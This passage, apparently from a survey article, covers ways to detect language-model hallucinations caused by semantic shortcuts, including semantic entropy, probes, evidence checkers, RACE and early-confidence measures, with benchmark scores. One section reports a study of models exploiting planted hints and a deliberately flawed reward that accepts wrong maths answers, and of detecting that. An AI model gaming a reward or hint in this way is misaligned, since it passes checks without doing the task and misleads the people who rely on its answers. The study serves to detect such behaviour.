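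None of these rates shows whether an error came from a missing fact or a semantic shortcut. Suppose a model answers "Shakespeare" to the Rosencrantz question. AA-Omniscience would count an incorrect answer and HalluHard would count an unsupported claim, whether the model lacked the fact or took the shortcut. Telling the two causes apart requires something like TrapQA's probes.

Repeating a question can help distinguish guessing from a semantic shortcut, but only partly. A guessing model's answers should vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, whereas a strong association should produce the same wrong answer nearly every time. However, a false fact that the model had learned would also produce a consistent wrong answer, and a shortcut can produce inconsistent answers if the association and the correct path are about equally strong.

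## Can shortcut errors be detected?

Unlike a benchmark's developers, people who ask a model about something unfamiliar don't have the correct answers, so researchers build detectors that estimate whether an answer is wrong. A detector may query the model again and look for disagreement, examine the model's internal states, or check the answer against outside evidence. Shortcut errors are hard to detect from the model alone, because a strong association can make a wrong answer as consistent and confident as a right one.

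### Asking the model again

The best-known way to measure disagreement is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the model's choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Stoppard" and "It was Tom Stoppard" go together. A second model can do this by checking whether two answers imply each other.
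3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of the answers that fall in group i.

Suppose a model answers the Rosencrantz question five times, naming Stoppard three times and Shakespeare twice. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model named five different writers, the entropy would be ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. If all five answers agreed, it would be zero. The detector flags a question when the entropy is above some threshold.

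The entropy is also zero if all five answers are "Shakespeare", so it cannot detect a shortcut that produces the same wrong answer every time. It can also miss weaker associations. A model that answers "Shakespeare" 95% of the time will give that answer in all five samples 77% of the time, and a model that gives it 80% of the time will do so in 33% of cases. Taking more samples would help detect these errors, but not those of a model that always answers "Shakespeare".

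*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) calls such errors "entrenched" if the model also gives the words of its answer a high probability. Checking that probability takes less compute, since it needs only one answer. The table shows which detectors, including judge models, should be able to catch each kind of error.

| | Answer changes between samples | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Repeated answers, judge | Judge with independent training only |
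| **Low probability** | Repeated answers, probability, judge | Probability, judge |

Chauhan tested 15 detectors on three models. On TriviaQA, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.844 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.675 for GPT-4o and 0.670 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chauhan's explanation is that more of the larger models' errors are entrenched. More of their few remaining errors may also come from ambiguous questions or bad reference answers, which no detector could be expected to find.

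Judge models do not detect these errors reliably. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from a different company and scored 0.651. On 500 questions that have no answer, no detection method scored above 0.587 for any model. The models repeatedly made up the same confident answers, and the judges had no better information to check them against.

### Looking inside the model

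The alternative is to train a probe on the model's internal states, in the hope that errors look different from the inside. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that these states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is right. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago can use the association to say correctly where he taught law, or to say wrongly that he was born there. (Their own example of a correct use is that he studied in Chicago, which he didn't.)

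Researchers gave two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 facts to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classified the error as driven by an association with the subject. LLaMA made 1,406 of these errors and 7,381 other errors.

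The table gives the AUROC of five detectors for LLaMA, each of which had to separate one kind of error from right answers.

| Signal | Association errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Internal state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

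Training the model to refuse had a similar limit. The model learned to refuse 82% of the prompts that led to the other errors but only 33% of those that led to association errors.

Some of this similarity comes from how Cheang and colleagues selected the association errors. They chose them by how much they depended on the subject, as right answers do, so the attention result is unsurprising. The selection doesn't explain the whole pattern, since probes on other internal states also did badly, even though they were trained specifically on association errors. A bigger gap in the evidence is that an error can depend on the subject without being a semantic shortcut. The researchers didn't check whether the model knew the right answer, or identify the association that misled it.

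These errors were also more common for famous subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular group and 1% of answers about the least popular. A detector that mostly catches errors about obscure people would miss many that ordinary users encounter.

### Detectors that take shortcuts

Detecting the other errors by popularity gave a score of 0.87 without using anything from inside LLaMA. A probe could get much of its score in the same way, by learning which questions are hard instead of whether the model encodes the answer.

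Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several ways a probe can predict a model's errors from features of the question. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the probe can do well by recognising history questions. It can also learn that yes-or-no questions are easier to get right. It can even benefit from mistakes in the dataset. For example, if the only accepted field for Daniel Bernoulli is physics, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and the probe can learn to predict errors on questions of that form.

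In their test, they train a classifier to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer a question correctly. The classifier's only input is the question as encoded by sBERT, a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, so it uses no information from inside LLaMA.

On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, this question-only classifier scored 0.826. A probe with access to LLaMA's internal states scored 0.888, so most of the probe's apparent performance could be achieved from the question alone. On five other datasets, the question-only classifier scored between about 0.67 and 0.70.

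Seo and colleagues then tested the detectors on subject areas that were absent from their training data:

| Detector on ParaRel | Familiar subject areas | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Confidence in a one-word answer | 0.692 | 0.731 |

The method in the last row uses the probabilities LLaMA gives to its first token when prompted to answer in one word. These probabilities contain far less information than the probe uses, yet the method did slightly better on new subjects, probably because they offer fewer question patterns to learn.

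Seo and colleagues estimate how much the model's own knowledge contributes by subtracting the question-only AUROC from the probe's. The difference is 0.06 on familiar subjects and 0.13 on new ones. This estimate is rough because AUROC can't exceed 1, so the probe can beat the question-only score of 0.826 on familiar subjects by at most 0.174. But the probe's fall from 0.888 on familiar subjects to 0.703 on new ones is informative without the subtraction.

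Learning the subject area can help a detector if its users ask the same kinds of question as those in its training data, but it does little to catch errors from semantic shortcuts. The Hamlet and Rosencrantz questions are about the same author's characters, so recognising the topic gives no basis for trusting one answer more than the other.

### Checking against evidence

An evidence checker compares the answer with documents or other outside information, as the chemistry study's program did with molecules. Its result doesn't depend on how confident the model was or how often it repeated the answer.

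Hu and colleagues compared this approach with detectors that have no evidence. They used Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TrapQA's scientist questions, in which a model chooses between two similar people. After Llama had answered, MiniCheck, a model that tests claims against documents, checked the answers against the scientists' full profiles. The last column covers only questions where Llama had both relevant facts.

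| Detector | What it uses | All questions | Both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SeSE | Repeated answers | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| ICR Probe | Internal states | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| Mid-layer probe | Internal states | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| SAPLMA | Internal states | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| MiniCheck, unilateral | Full profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
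| MiniCheck, contrastive | Full profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

Semantic entropy was barely better than guessing, as one would expect if Llama often repeated the same wrong name. Hu and colleagues say that Llama often makes these errors with high confidence. The internal-state detectors did somewhat better, and one reached 0.730 on the questions where Llama knew both facts. This suggests that knowledge-deployment failures leave some trace inside the model, but that detector still ranked an error below a right answer 27% of the time, which is too often for a reliable safeguard.

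The large difference between the two versions of MiniCheck probably arises because the wrong scientist's profile supports most of the description but not the decisive statement. Comparing the candidates draws attention to that statement.

MiniCheck's score of 0.987 isn't directly comparable with the other detectors' scores, because MiniCheck had documents containing the facts that settle the question, while the others had only Llama's answers or internal activity. The newer models in TrapQA's main experiment made almost no errors when their prompts included the same documents. The high score therefore mostly shows that these questions are easy with the right documents.

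Outside a benchmark, a checker has to find those documents itself, and it usually doesn't have two candidate answers to compare. A page may also omit the decisive fact, especially when that fact is negative, such as "never received the Nobel Prize". Checking against evidence is still the most promising approach for confident errors, but TrapQA doesn't test whether a checker can find the right documents, which is likely to be the hardest part.

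### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

A detector can compare a reasoning model's chains of thought as well as its answers. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the city where a multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four responses from a small DeepSeek model said New York, but one reached that answer through "Smith & Nance", another through the advertising company Ogilvy, and the third through Smith Barney.

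Their detector, RACE, first uses an 8-billion-parameter model to condense each chain of thought to its main steps. It then adds up four scores, where a higher total means a greater risk of error:

- **Contradiction:** how much the main response's steps conflict with the reasoning in the other samples, with more weight on steps that seem important to the answer.
- **Answer uncertainty:** a version of semantic entropy that multiplies each group's share by the average similarity of the answers in it.
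- **Poor alignment:** how uncertain the sampled answers look to a model that has read the main reasoning.
- **Speculation:** the share of names in the full chain of thought that don't survive in the condensed version.

RACE beat all existing detectors in 27 of 28 combinations of seven reasoning models and four question sets, with AUROC between 0.721 and 0.910. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where RACE scored 0.774 and semantic entropy scored 0.803. The gains were usually a few hundredths. For example, with QwQ-32B on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, RACE scored 0.810 and the best alternative scored 0.782.

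Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the reasoning. On HotpotQA, the contradiction score alone reached 0.750 to 0.798 across five models, while the speculation score alone never exceeded 0.574. RACE also transferred fairly well. The same condensing model worked for all seven reasoning models and on datasets it wasn't trained on. But all four datasets contain factual questions, and the best weights for the four scores varied between models and datasets.

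Wang and colleagues didn't separate shortcut errors from other errors. RACE should detect a shortcut if the model invents a different justification each time, as in the New York example. It would be less likely to detect one if the model writes "all three characters are in *Hamlet*, so the author is Shakespeare" in every sample, because both the answer and the reasoning would be consistent.

### Confidence that rises too early

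Another clue is how early the model settles on its answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* that a model working through a problem should become more confident as it completes more steps, while one taking a shortcut may be confident from the start.

The detection method interrupts the chain of thought after each step, makes the model begin its answer, and measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The entropy is about 0.1 nats if one token has a 98% chance and another has 2%, and 2.3 nats if ten tokens are equally likely. Low entropy counts as high confidence. The detector flags responses in which confidence was high for much of the reasoning, as measured by a large area under the confidence curve.

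The researchers created shortcuts in three ways. They told the model that a Stanford professor favoured the right answer, planted the answer in the prompt without comment, or trained the model with a flawed reward, which in maths, for example, also accepted any number divisible by 5. A response counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only with the help of the hint or the flaw. The table shows the range of AUROC across three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

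| Source of the shortcut | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.784–0.827 | 0.637–0.710 |
| Planted answer | 0.858–0.944 | 0.688–0.774 |
| Flawed reward | 0.904–0.952 | 0.702–0.773 |

The highest scores came from models whose training rewarded the shortcut, which may make the pattern unusually clear. Detection was harder in code, possibly because the answers are longer and less can be predicted from the first token.

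Asking a model about its own confidence worked badly. In one test, the model was asked whether its reasoning so far would lead to a passing answer. This method scored below 0.5 in all three maths settings, so the model tended to report less confidence when it was taking a shortcut. Having GPT-4o judge the written responses also worked less well than the confidence method. That comparison is a bit unfair to GPT-4o because its prompt template included the response but not the question containing the hint.

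The method seems unlikely to work on questions that mostly require recall. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 often settled early on correct answers. Early confidence is suspicious on a hard maths problem but normal on a question like who wrote *Hamlet*. Zhang and colleagues used challenging maths problems and code tasks with checkable answers, and they acknowledge that they haven't extended the method to open-ended tasks.

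### Predicting the effect of irrelevant details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, try to predict errors before the model writes anything. They wrote 155 groups of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and gives the floor area of the laboratory. A computer algebra program confirmed that the detail was irrelevant in every group.

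Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the smallest floor and the largest, so its probability fell by a factor of about 2.8. A group of versions of a problem counts as "sensitive" if the log-probability of the correct answer falls by at least 0.5 nats from the first version to any other. By that measure, Qwen was sensitive on 50.0% of 140 groups and Llama-3.1-8B on 22.9%.

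Across the 100 groups where the distractor was an irrelevant number, the number's closeness to the answer had almost no correlation with the size of the effect. Some of the largest effects did occur when the two were close. In one problem with an answer of 6.928 newton metres, a distractor of 6.9 cut the answer's probability by a factor of more than 20,000.

A probe on Qwen's internal state at the end of the prompt predicted which groups were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the words of the problem scored 0.651, so the probe used more than the problem's wording. A classifier based on the entropy of Qwen's next-token probabilities scored 0.727. Across the 135 groups compared, the 95% interval for the difference between the probe and the entropy classifier ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so there is no good evidence that using the internal state was better than using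 the output probabilities.

Sensitivity also differs from hallucination, because a model can be sensitive and still answer every version correctly. A second probe, trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, was about as good at predicting sensitivity (0.766), which suggests that sensitivity and correctness are related. But most of the signal remained after Mishra and colleagues removed the part that this second probe could explain.

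It is unclear whether the probe transfers to new problems. On 15 groups of problems written after training, a version of the probe scored 0.820 overall, but only 0.667 and 0.688 within the two kinds of problem. Much of the overall score came from telling the two kinds apart. When the researchers held out a whole area of physics at a time, the probe scored 0.750, but they couldn't distinguish this from the results with shuffled labels (p = 0.368).
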